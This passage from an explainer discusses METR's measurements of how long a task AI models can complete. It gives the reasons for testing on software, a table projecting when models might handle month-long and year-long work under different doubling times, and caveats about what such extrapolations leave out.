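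Rein accepted on AXRP that tests in the areas developers focus on can overstate what models can do elsewhere, but he gave several reasons for choosing software anyway. Some of the dangers that METR worries about depend on skill in software, cybersecurity and AI research, and programs can score such work easily. He also argued that if the training methods are general, companies could apply them to other kinds of work fairly easily once that is profitable. On this view, progress in software is an early sign of progress elsewhere. The weak results on tasks that need judgment suggest that other work could lag far behind software where nobody knows how to score success.

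### Extrapolating to month-long work

METR itself relies on the trend for short forecasts. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the trend by six months to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do by then. A mistake about the doubling time has a limited effect over such a short period. Over six months, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and a seven-month one by 1.8, whereas over three years the factors are 512 and 35.

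Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the two rates give these dates for longer tasks:

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Even at the slower rate, AI would reach a month of work earlier than the range of late 2028 to early 2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is more cautious, and mentions that if recent trends hold, AI could match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade.

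These dates rest on the assumption that a month-long task differs from a 27-hour one only in the ways that a 27-hour task differs from shorter ones. This could be roughly true for self-contained programming with a clear goal. But in most month-long projects, the people who want the work often change their minds when they see a first version, colleagues have information that isn't in any file, and part of the job is deciding what counts as finished.

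If such demands grow steadily with length, so that each doubling beyond 27 hours requires 50% more added ability than earlier doublings did, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months and the date for month-long projects moves only from September 2027 to early 2028. If models have to acquire a skill that the suite never tests, such as knowing when to ask a colleague, the horizon on real projects could stall for much longer while the horizon METR measures kept rising. The past trend doesn't indicate how long, because no model has needed that skill to score points on the suite.

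Testing these forecasts will also get harder. A baseliner needs at least a month to finish a month-long task, and METR would want several baseliners for each task. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon will grow tenfold in the time a person takes to finish a year-long task.
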